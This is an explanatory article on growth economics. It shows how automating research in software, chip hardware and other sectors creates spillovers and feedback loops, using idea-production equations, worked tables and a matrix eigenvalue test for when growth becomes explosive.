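# How automating research in one sector speeds research in others: spillovers and feedback loops between technologies

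## Research sectors, spillovers and feedback loops

Research in one field often makes research in another field more productive. Computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI) are a current example. Better chips let developers train and run better AI systems, and engineers use AI systems to help design the next chips. An advance in either field can therefore lead to further advances in the same field by improving the other.

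Economists who study how technologies affect each other's progress divide research into sectors, each of which improves a particular technology. The main sectors here are software (the algorithms behind AI), hardware quality (how many calculations a chip performs) and general research, which covers everything else, from drugs to farm machinery. A spillover is the speed-up that progress in one sector gives to another. Some spillovers pass through AI, as when a better algorithm improves the AI that assists chip designers. Others do not depend on AI, as when a new measuring instrument from a physics laboratory helps chipmakers. When spillovers lead out of a sector and eventually back into it, the sectors form a feedback loop.

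Software and chips are special because both are inputs to AI labour, the work AI does in place of people. In the lecture slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) model AI labour as the product of software quality, the number of chips and the calculations per chip. Doubling any one of the three therefore doubles the AI labour available to chip design and every other field that uses it.

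As AI takes over part of the research in several sectors, the questions are how much faster each sector moves and whether the gains from feedback loops can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A loop can exist without its gains being large enough to do so. Davidson and colleagues end their slides with an example from farming: tractors produce more food, more food supports more people, and more people design better tractors. They leave open whether that loop had already put the economy on track for runaway growth. If it had not, they suggest, one reason is that new ideas became harder to find too quickly. They argue that ideas become harder to find more slowly in software and hardware than in the rest of the economy.

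### How research effort becomes progress

Growth economists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas:

dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

A technology's growth rate can be written as (dS/dt)/S = L^λ / S^β, where S is the level the technology has reached, dS/dt is the speed at which that level rises, and L is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers. More effort raises the growth rate. If β is positive, a higher level lowers it, because the easier discoveries have already been made. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the field, uses this form and traces it to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones.

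The exponents λ and β are the powers to which the equation raises research effort and technology. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling effort only doubles the speed of progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for earlier ones. In an equation built from powers, each exponent is also an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. With λ = 0.5, a 1% increase in effort therefore raises the speed of progress by about 0.5%.

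The exponent β measures diminishing returns, or how fast progress gets harder as the technology advances. With β = 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r. In this example r is 0.5, so a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually leaves the technology about 0.5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

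In balanced growth, each quantity grows at its own constant rate. The growth rate L^λ / S^β stays constant only if its numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when the technology grows r times as fast as research effort. If the number of researchers rises by 2% a year and r is 0.5, the technology improves by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, the growth rate falls towards zero.

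Estimates of r differ widely between sectors. Trammell and Korinek report about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and about 5 for semiconductors, where chip efficiency grew roughly five times as fast as the research workforce behind it. They note that the semiconductor figure holds only if chip research drew no help from other industries. If spillovers from optics or materials contributed, chip researchers were less productive than the figure suggests. Also, with Bloom and colleagues' data one can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be high or both low.

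### One technology that improves itself

Now suppose that the researchers are machines, and that S is the quality of those machines. Better machines mean more research effort, so effort no longer needs a separate place in the equation, which shrinks to

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

In this simplified version, β is the net effect of two forces. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes them as the drag of ideas getting harder to find and the push of machines that conduct research on themselves. (Once AI's help has its own term, β again means only the drag.) How S grows depends on the sign of β. The table works through one illustrative value for each case, with S starting at 1 and time in arbitrary units.

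| β | Level at time t | Level at t = 1 | Level at t = 1.9 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | falls towards zero |
| 0 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | constant |
| −0.5 | 1 / (1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | rises without limit |

With β above zero, each doubling takes longer than the one before. In this example, the first three take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 units of time. With β at zero, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. With β below zero, the doublings get shorter, and the first three here take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Because each takes about 71% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of exactly 2 units of time, so the equation has no finite solution at t = 2.

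Economists call this explosive or hyperbolic growth, and they call the date at which the model reaches infinity a singularity. Exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity at a finite date. A higher starting level brings the singularity forward. If S starts at 4 instead of 1, the same equation reaches infinity at t = 1.

No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before the singularity. Trammell and Korinek note that if the pool of possible technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without bound, and that natural resources may also come to limit output. A model with a negative β therefore describes a period of accelerating growth, but not how that period ends.

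### Good's argument

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than the equation's use for AI. The British mathematician Irving John Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

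Good's premises can all be true without an explosion. In the example with β = 0.5, every generation of machines designs a better one, the process never stops, and S eventually passes any given level, including levels far above human intelligence. Yet the growth rate falls the whole time. Good's reasoning establishes that improvement continues, but not whether each improvement arrives sooner or later than the last. An explosion in the economists' sense requires improvements to keep arriving sooner, by enough to push β below zero.

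Automating research can also speed up growth without making it explosive. With r at 1/3 and a growing population, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating all research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half, a 50% increase from a low base. They assume that human labour remains essential in ordinary production. They also treat technology as a single stock, so their calculation leaves out any difference between chip research, which appears to have high returns, and other research.

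### From a single equation to a network of sectors

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) brought Good's question into growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated research as a bundle of tasks, such as analysing data, running experiments or sequencing genomes, and asked what happens as machines take over more of them. The answer depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. They thought it natural to assume that research tasks are poor substitutes, so that the tasks still done by people limit the pace of research as a whole. On that assumption, a one-off increase in automation raises the level of technology but normally not its long-run growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth is faster but still steady. The model can reach a singularity only when machines do every research task.

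They also showed that the answer changes under a Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. Plenty of one input can then always make up for a shortage of another, so partial automation can be enough for explosive growth. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in research and half in the production of goods, and growth is explosive if output responds strongly enough to new ideas (an elasticity above 0.5). Researchers have disagreed ever since about which of these two pictures of human bottlenecks is right, and algebra can't settle the question because it depends on how research actually works.

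Aghion and colleagues modeled a single stock of ideas, while other economists were studying how knowledge moves between many. Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego, in 2011, and later Ernest Liu and Song Ma built models of what economists now call an innovation network, in which each industry's research draws on the knowledge of others. These models include the kind of spillovers and feedback loops that link software and chips. They also assume constant returns across the network, so growth rates would not rise if every technology doubled at once. This assumption is convenient for studying where a country should direct its research spending, but it rules out explosive growth from the start.

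In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher of AI's economic effects, approached the subject through AI forecasting. His compute-centric model simulated AI taking over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy as the computing power behind it grew. The model included all the feedback loops, but it had many interacting parts, which makes it hard to tell which loop is responsible for a given result.

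Davidson then worked with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek on a version they could solve on paper. Their April 2025 slides start from a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that automating AI research would be "enough" to set off intense feedback loops and that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Davidson and colleagues replaced the single technology with three (software, hardware quality and general productivity) and let AI do a share of the work in each. They derived an early form of the explosion threshold, the combined loop strength above which growth in the model is explosive. The slides also include the one-sector equation, with φ in place of the −β used above.

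The slides list the model's limitations, starting with its treatment of bottlenecks. The authors used the Cobb-Douglas formula throughout, so in the model a shortage of data or computing power can never stop progress altogether. The model also leaves out the time it takes to build factories and does not explain what causes tasks to become automated. The authors made no claim about accelerations that fall short of an explosion. They also flagged the quality of their parameter estimates, which is a serious limitation because the model's conclusion depends on whether a sum of such estimates exceeds 1.

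Davidson, Halperin and colleagues published the fuller version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, in May 2026 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates papers for discussion before peer review. They generalise the three technologies to an innovation network of any number of sectors, and drop the constant returns that Ngai, Samaniego, Liu and Ma had imposed. They distinguish a technological loop, which runs between research sectors, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing hardware, which raise output again. Korinek has since moved to the Anthropic Institute, though Davidson and colleagues state in their column that he did this research at the University of Virginia.

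The paper also addresses bottlenecks, the first item on the old list of omissions. Davidson and colleagues now argue that explosive growth is still possible despite bottlenecks, provided that machines take over new tasks fast enough. This condition is demanding because automation must keep outpacing the tasks that only people can do.

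## How automation in one sector speeds research in another

An automation spillover occurs when progress in one sector speeds research in another by improving AI. For example, better algorithms improve the AI that helps design chips. The size of the spillover depends on how much the first sector's progress improves AI and how much of the second sector's research is done by AI.

### From tasks to the idea equation

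Research in any sector consists of many tasks. Davidson and colleagues let AI do a fraction f of them, the automation share, and people do the rest. The Cobb-Douglas formula then combines both kinds of work into research effort, L:

L = H^(1−f) × A^f

Here H is the number of human researchers and A is AI labour. With f = 0.2, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Doubling the number of human researchers multiplies it by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, because people still do most of the tasks.

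AI labour is, as before, a product:

A = K × Q

K is the number of chips working for the sector, and Q is the quality of the AI, or how much research work each chip can do. Each sector's technology S contributes a factor S^σ to Q, where σ is the sector's relevance to AI. Software and hardware quality both have a σ of 1, while farm machinery has a σ of 0. Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so better tractors don't change Q.

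The last step is to put this research effort into the idea equation. For a sector i, the growth rate of technology becomes

growth rate of S_i = H^((1−f)λ) × K^(fλ) × Q^(fλ) / S_i^β

where H, K, f, λ and β all belong to sector i. Q is the only term that other sectors can change. If sector j's technology enters Q as S_j^σ_j, raising Q to the power fλ gives S_j the exponent f_i × λ_i × σ_j. This exponent is the strength of the automation spillover from j to i.

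The three factors correspond to three steps. A 1% improvement in sector j raises AI quality by σ_j percent. That raises research effort in sector i by f_i σ_j percent, and λ_i converts the extra effort into faster progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same rule for more complicated systems. They draw each variable as a point and each influence as an arrow labeled with an elasticity, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add the products.

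The table shows how many times faster hardware research runs when software improves but the number of chip researchers, their chips and the level of hardware technology stay the same. Both λ and σ equal 1 in this illustration.

| Automation share of hardware research | Software improves 2 times | Software improves 10 times | Software improves 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.035 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
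| 20% | 1.15 | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Doubling software makes hardware research 3.5% faster at an automation share of 5%, and 15% faster at 20%. The 5% row matches the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that share for every sector outside software. To double the speed of hardware research, software would have to improve about a millionfold at 5%, but only 32-fold at 20%. If overlapping work cuts λ to 0.5, the speed-up from one doubling of software falls to 1.7% at 5% and 7% at 20%.

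These figures depend heavily on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which better AI can always make up for a shortage of people. If research instead needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 20% of them, people can concentrate on the other 80%. That makes the project at most 25% faster than it would be without AI, however much the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues allow for cases in between by letting the elasticity fall as other inputs, such as human judgement or computing power for experiments, become scarce.

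The automation share, f, is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because tasks differ in importance. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to any input equals that input's share of research spending. In the Cobb-Douglas case, f is the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. A laboratory whose AI writes most of the code but costs only 5% of the research budget would have an f of 0.05. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers.

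### Automation against a sector's own diminishing returns

When sector i itself is relevant to AI, its technology appears twice in the growth equation. It appears in the denominator with the exponent β, and it also appears inside Q, where it speeds research up. Combining the two gives a net exponent in the denominator of

β_i − f_i × λ_i × σ_i

In the one-sector equation, β stood for this net effect. If β is 0.8 and λ and σ are again 1, the net exponent is 0.6 at an automation share of 20%, so progress still gets harder, but less quickly than it would without AI. At 80% the exponent is zero, and growth holds steady. At 100% it is −0.2, and growth accelerates.

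A sector with σ = 1 starts to accelerate on its own when its automation share exceeds 1/r, where r is the returns to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, so the required share would be between 53% and 83%. Chan and colleagues warn that their estimates rest on limited data and stylised assumptions. In a rough calibration for software, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. At that value, even full automation would only keep software growth constant. Feedback loops with other sectors would lower the required share.

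In a sector with σ = 0, automating research does not change β, however much of the research AI takes over. For example, automating all of drug discovery would leave its β unchanged, because a better drug does not improve the AI that looks for drugs.

### When one sector can speed up another

Automation spills over from sector j to sector i only if AI does some of the research in i and progress in j improves AI. If either f_i or σ_j is zero, so is their product. These two conditions sort sectors into four types.

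| What the sector does | AI does part of its research | Its progress improves AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends and receives | yes | yes | software research with AI programmers |
| Only sends | no | yes | chip research done entirely by people |
| Only receives | yes | no | drug discovery with AI help |
| Neither | no | no | boatbuilding by craftsmen who work without AI |

The boatbuilders are cut off only from automation spillovers. They can still benefit from a new glue or a better saw, since direct spillovers do not pass through AI.

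The exponent depends on the receiver's automation share, not the sender's. The receiver's share determines how much of any improvement in AI it can use, so hardware research gains about four times as much from a doubling of software at 20% automation as it does at 5%. Chip researchers who use no AI themselves still make AI systems more productive when they design a faster chip. Automating their work affects how soon the faster chip arrives, but not how much a given improvement in chips helps software research.

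A sector can change type when AI takes over its first tasks. Davidson and colleagues treat automation shares as given in the simplest version of their model, but progress elsewhere may also raise them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, 2026) studies one way this could happen, in which data from one task help to automate others. In its simulations with complementary tasks, making each task's data more useful for other tasks gives automation a one-time boost but does not change its long-run speed. Spreading the same help over a wider range of tasks makes little difference, because the model's supply of data is already balanced across tasks.

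Even with this help, automation in their simulations rises slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so the increase from year 1 to year 10 isn't repeated until year 100. Spillovers matter more when tasks can replace each other, because automation then declines over time without them but rises with them. Farboodi and colleagues model tasks in general, so their results apply to research sectors only by analogy. But they suggest that a sector with little automation won't necessarily catch up quickly just because AI has learned related work elsewhere.

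### Following an automation shock

Suppose that AI suddenly takes over most software research, and that software, which used to double every year, now doubles every three months. On the day of the shock, hardware research runs no faster than the day before, since the AI that chip designers use is still the same. The spillover builds up as software improves. At an automation share of 5%, software progress had been adding 3.5% a year to the speed of hardware research, and now it adds 15%. At 20%, the annual gain goes from 15% to 74%. (These are illustrations with λ and σ at 1, and they leave out the growing difficulty of chip research itself.)

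The same software improvements help research in drug discovery, materials science and every other field where AI does part of the work. If a single level of AI quality applies across all fields, as Davidson and colleagues assume, no field needs separate inventions to benefit.

A shock to hardware research also spreads, but with a longer delay. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies can use improved software in research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually have to wait for years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. A new chip design raises AI quality only once factories have produced the chips and data centres have installed them. The average chip in use improves more slowly than the best design until enough new chips replace or join the old ones.

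If the shock instead hits drug discovery and AI takes over all of its research, drug research can speed up straight away because the automated tasks no longer wait for people. It also gains more from later improvements in AI. Doubling software would make it twice as fast, compared with 15% faster at an automation share of 20%. But better drugs do not raise AI quality, so software and hardware research gets no automation spillover in return.

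Drug discovery would also depend on other sectors to sustain its new pace. Once machines replaced its researchers, the long-run growth rate of drug technology would be r times the growth rate of AI labour. If r were one third, the figure Trammell and Korinek report for the economy as a whole, and AI labour grew by 30% a year, drug technology would improve by about 10% a year. If AI labour stopped growing, drug progress would slow again. An advance in medicine could still help AI research through the economic loop, by raising output that pays for more chips.

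### Shared quality and scarce chips

Once someone has found a better algorithm, chip designers, chemists and software engineers can all use it at the same time. Economists call such goods non-rival. Chips are rival, because a chip being used to search for new drugs can't be used to design another chip at the same time. A sector's AI labour is the quality of its algorithms multiplied by the number of chips it has, so a sector can get better algorithms and still fall behind if it loses chips.

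In the growth equation, K and Q both have the exponent fλ, so doubling AI quality speeds up a sector's research exactly as much as doubling its chips. If AI quality doubles but the sector loses half its chips, the two changes cancel out. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing each sector's share of the chips, so that every sector gets proportionally more when the total supply grows and none gains at another's expense.

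Companies can move chips to wherever they expect the highest return. In an invented example, software research is 80% automated and uses 40,000 chips, while drug research is 20% automated and uses 10,000. Moving 5,000 chips from drugs to software makes software research about 10% faster and drug research about 13% slower. Drug researchers eventually benefit from the better software, but this may take a long time. If software would otherwise have doubled every year, growing 10% faster would take about ten years to produce the one extra doubling that makes up for the lost chips. The wait could be shorter if better software speeds up software research further, or longer if returns diminish.

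Reallocating chips can speed up a sector's research only up to a limit, while improving AI quality has no such limit. A sector with 5% of all chips can increase its supply at most 20-fold by taking chips from others. At an automation share of 20%, this would give a one-time increase in its research speed to about 1.8 times the original. Davidson and colleagues' assumption of fixed shares is therefore less of a problem for studying long-run growth than for predicting progress in particular fields over a few years.

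Shares of computing power can change a great deal in a short time. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so part of the increase reflects a very small base. The computing power also moved within one company's research, not from one sector to another. But the example shows that a company will reassign computing power quickly when AI becomes useful for a new kind of work.

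Research needs chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An AI researcher that proposes more experiments needs more chips to run them. If the company takes those chips from its AI researchers, AI labour falls. If it takes them from projects in other fields, faster software research slows work in the sectors that the new software was supposed to help.

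### Can one AI quality serve every sector?

Every calculation above uses a single Q, so when software doubles, AI becomes twice as productive at writing code, designing chips and planning laboratory experiments. Cunningham and colleagues question a similar assumption by dividing AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, AI uses only its narrow capabilities to improve AI, so progress in algorithms can keep accelerating while progress in broad capabilities does not.

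They suggest that the two might separate. Conventional scaling, meaning larger training runs with more data, may be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But practical work in other areas may need training data that nobody has collected. Each further improvement in algorithms would then add less to broad capabilities.

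Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate subtracts this weakening from the strength of the loop. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes new improvements arrive 1.2% faster. Because 1.2 is greater than 1, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises. But if the same 1% rise also reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to algorithmic efficiency by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so their growth rate falls. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate in a self-sustaining way, but people outside AI research might barely notice.

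Cunningham and colleagues leave models with several research sectors to future work, but their idea is easy to add to the spillover exponent by giving each pair of sectors its own relevance σ, instead of using one σ for each sending sector. For example, software might have a σ of 1 for the AI that does software research and 0.3 for the AI that does laboratory research. At an automation share of 20%, doubling software would then make laboratory research 4% faster instead of 15%. Assuming a common quality is probably safer for hardware, because a faster chip can run both biology models and coding models.

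Relevance might also fall over time within software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the computation, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many. Software research could therefore go through a "growth spurt" that stalls once the part AI cannot improve limits further gains, which would also weaken the spillovers to other sectors.

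Some evidence suggests that a common quality underlies performance on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means identical rankings. So models that do well at one kind of test tend to do well at others. In a separate post, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation across 39 benchmarks. "Claudiness" is a smaller, second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

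However, rank correlations do not measure how much gains in one subject carry over to another. If every advance in coding raised biology scores by a tenth as much, the two rankings could still be identical. Most of these models also improved through larger training runs that covered many subjects at once. A company whose AI researchers concentrate on whatever speeds up AI research could produce models with a different balance of skills.

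Swapping the AI inside a research system gives a more direct test. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI scientist called Faraday that hands its programming work to a separate coding model. Its developers took a version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as the coding model and switched it to the stronger GPT-5.5. Without retraining, Faraday scored higher on scientific tasks it had not trained on. This is close to what the theory describes, because a gain in software improved research in another field. But GPT-5.5 may be better than GPT-5.4 mini at many things besides coding, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of coding skill.

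Chip design also seems to benefit from general models. The preprint *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated systems using models with no special training on chips found chip architectures two to three times better than those designed by people. It also predicts better results from models that learn from chipmakers' private knowledge. If this is right, better general models will lead to better chip designs, but chip designers will need to use their own data to get the most out of them.

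AI performance still varies widely between scientific fields. *NatureBench* (2026) tested ten coding agents on problems from papers in the *Nature* family of journals. The agents matched the published results 60.0% of the time in relational reasoning, 37.5% in protein biology and only 17.9% in biomedical modelling. All ten found roughly the same fields difficult, which could reflect a shared underlying quality. But we cannot tell from a low score in one year how quickly a field will benefit from better AI. Measuring this would require repeating the test with successive models and comparing the gains in each field.

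How researchers check their results may explain part of the difference. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can change a piece of AI software, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. Models can learn from many such attempts. In biology, feedback may be slower, less reliable and more expensive, so an AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. Chip design probably lies between software and laboratory biology, since engineers can simulate a design but must eventually manufacture it. AI can also do fewer of the physical tasks in laboratory work, which keeps the automation share low even if the AI is very good at planning experiments.

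Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI that excels only at improving benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, which could make up for the shortage of data in other fields. But they think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in mathematics and computational chemistry and slow progress in fields where results are harder to check.

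## When two or more sectors form a feedback loop

Two sectors form a bilateral loop when progress in each speeds up research in the other. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, this can happen through AI only if the automation share f and the relevance to AI σ are both above zero in each sector. Software and hardware research meet this condition once chip designers use any AI. Software and drug discovery do not, because drug discovery has a σ of zero. A chained loop is a path of one-way links that passes through at least three sectors and returns to the one where it began.

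According to Cunningham and colleagues, most technologies arguably have some feedback effects. But they cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate, so any feedback loops in these industries were too weak to sustain growth by themselves.

### Following a gain around a loop

Suppose that technology 2 becomes 1% better and stays that way. Research in sector 1 then speeds up by f₁λ₁σ₂ percent, the exponent of the automation spillover. The speed-up fades, since each advance in sector 1 makes the next one harder to find. By the time research has slowed to its old pace, technology 1 is higher than it would otherwise have been by f₁λ₁σ₂/β₁ percent. This is the strength of the link from sector 2 to sector 1:

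s₁₂ = f₁ × λ₁ × σ₂ / β₁ = r₁ × f₁ × σ₂

The receiving sector comes first in the subscript, so s₂₁ is the strength of the link in the other direction.

For simplicity, suppose that each sector speeds up only the other. A 1% gain in technology 1 eventually raises technology 2 by s₂₁ percent, which raises technology 1 by a further s₁₂ × s₂₁ percent. If s₁₂ is 2 and s₂₁ is 0.4, the product is 0.8. The original 1% gain then brings another 0.8%, then 0.64%, then 0.51%, and so on, and all the gains, including the original, add up to 5%. If s₂₁ is 0.6 instead, the product is 1.2, so each trip around the loop brings a larger gain than the last and the total grows without limit.

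Growth with two such sectors is therefore explosive if s₁₂ × s₂₁ exceeds 1. One link can be below 1 if the other is large enough. In the example, a link of 0.6 is enough because the link in the other direction is 2.

### The matrix test

Real loops are more complicated than this because a sector that sends and receives spillovers through AI also speeds up its own research. Davidson and colleagues give a test for any number of sectors in Proposition 1 of their paper. They put the links in a matrix, a table of numbers with a row for each receiving sector and a column for each sending sector.

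This example uses invented automation shares. AI does half of software research, where r is 1, and 12% of hardware research, where r is 5. σ is 1 in both sectors.

| | From software | From hardware |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To hardware | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The upper left and lower right entries show each sector's effect on itself. Now suppose both technologies gain 1%. In the first round, software responds to its own 1% and to hardware's 1%, so it gains another 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%. Hardware gains another 0.6% + 0.6% = 1.2%. In the second round, both sectors respond to these new gains, and so on.

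| Round | Gain in software | Gain in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 1.10% | 1.32% |
| 3 | 1.21% | 1.45% |

After the first round, the gains in both sectors grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it would be the same if the initial gain had been in only software or only hardware. If AI did only 4% of hardware research, both entries in the bottom row would be 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, and the gains would shrink by 30% each round.

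In the simpler example without self-links, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of s₁₂ × s₂₁, because an effect takes two rounds to return to the sector where it began. The eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when the product does.

If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, each gain sets off smaller and smaller ones. Technology then grows at a steady rate only if some outside input, such as the number of researchers or chips, keeps growing. With constant inputs, growth slows towards zero. At exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate even with constant inputs. If inputs keep growing, the growth rate rises every year but stays finite at every date. Above 1, growth is explosive even with constant inputs.

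The matrix does not include the number of researchers or chips. A government that doubles its spending on chip research will get better chips sooner, but it won't change the eigenvalue unless it also changes how much of the research AI does or how research effort turns into progress. The speed of growth alone therefore doesn't show whether a loop has passed the threshold.

### Adding up the sectors

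When all links run through AI, the test becomes much simpler. Sectors in this case affect each other only by changing the quality of AI, Q, so it is enough to follow Q around the loop. Suppose that Q rises by 1%. Sector i's technology eventually rises by r_i × f_i percent in response. This raises Q by r_i × f_i × σ_i percent. The total that comes back to Q is the sum over all sectors:

r₁ × f₁ × σ₁ + r₂ × f₂ × σ₂ + …

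If this sum exceeds 1, each rise in Q leads to a larger one, and growth is explosive (Davidson and colleagues' Corollary 1). In the example, software contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and hardware contributes 5 × 0.12 = 0.6. Neither would lead to explosive growth alone, but their sum is 1.1, which is also the eigenvalue of the matrix.

One might expect a higher total. Software's effect on itself is 0.5, hardware's effect on itself is 0.6, and the loop between them has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which seems to make 1.4. But this counts the same contributions twice, as the algebra for two sectors shows. Write a for software's effect on itself and b for hardware's, and assume that both are below 1. A 1% gain in software grows to 1/(1 − a) percent once software's effects on itself have played out, and a gain in hardware grows by a factor of 1/(1 − b). A trip around the loop between them therefore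 multiplies a gain by s₁₂ × s₂₁ / ((1 − a)(1 − b)). This factor is greater than 1 if

s₁₂ × s₂₁ > (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

The left side also equals ab, because s₁₂ × s₂₁ = (r₁f₁σ₂) × (r₂f₂σ₁), which can be rearranged as (r₁f₁σ₁) × (r₂f₂σ₂). The ab terms on the two sides cancel, leaving a + b > 1.

The links between the sectors still matter a great deal. If better software improved only the AI used in software research, and better hardware only the AI used in hardware research, the matrix would have 0.5 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue would then be 0.6. With the links, it is 1.1, so a bilateral loop adds the two sectors' strengths together but does not raise the total beyond their sum.

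With pooling, automating even a small share of research is important in sectors with high returns to research. In this example, each percentage point of automation adds 0.05 to the sum in hardware and 0.01 in software. If AI did all software research, software would contribute exactly 1, and any automation of hardware research would push the sum over the threshold.

Loops can speed up growth a lot even when the sum is below the threshold for explosive growth. If researchers and chips increase at a steady rate, the loops multiply the long-run growth rate of AI quality by 1/(1 − sum). With a sum of 0.5, AI quality grows twice as fast as it would if its improvement didn't feed back into research. With a sum of 0.8 it grows five times as fast, and with 0.9 ten times.

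Near the threshold, though, small errors in the estimates change the conclusion. For example, the semiconductor figure of 5 used here for hardware is too high if chip research drew on other industries. If the true value is 4, hardware contributes 0.48 instead of 0.6, and the total falls from 1.1 to 0.98.

### Loops through three or more sectors

With automation spillovers alone, the equations allow a chained loop only among sectors that all form bilateral loops with each other. Suppose that sector 1 speeds up sector 2, sector 2 speeds up sector 3, and sector 3 speeds up sector 1. Each sector sends a spillover, so its σ is above zero, and receives one, so its f is above zero. Sector 2 must then speed up sector 1 as well, because the strength of that link is r₁ × f₁ × σ₂ and none of these factors is zero. The same reasoning applies to every other pair.

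A third sector can still strengthen the network. Research on cooling data centres might improve AI slightly by letting chips run faster. If its r is 1, its f is 0.1 and its σ is 0.2, it raises the sum in the example by 0.02, from 1.10 to 1.12. The longer path through all three sectors adds no further term to the sum.

This changes when sectors help each other without going through AI. For example, AI might help discover a new insulating material, which might help chipmakers directly. Materials research then links software to chips even if its own σ is zero.

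The condition for explosive growth also changes if progress in a sector improves AI more for some kinds of research than for others. Suppose gains in sector 1 improved only the AI used in sector 2, gains in sector 2 only the AI used in sector 3, and gains in sector 3 only the AI used in sector 1. The three sectors would form a loop, even though no two of them would form one on their own. Growth would be explosive if the product of the three links' strengths exceeded 1.

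The simple sum no longer works in such cases. In the software and hardware example, if better software helps the AI used in chip design only 30% as much as it helps the AI used in software research, the entry for the link from software to hardware falls from 0.6 to 0.18. The two sectors' effects on themselves still add up to 1.1, but the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is now about 0.85, so growth is no longer explosive. The pooling result therefore depends on the assumption that all sectors share a single AI quality.

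### Multiplying and adding elasticities

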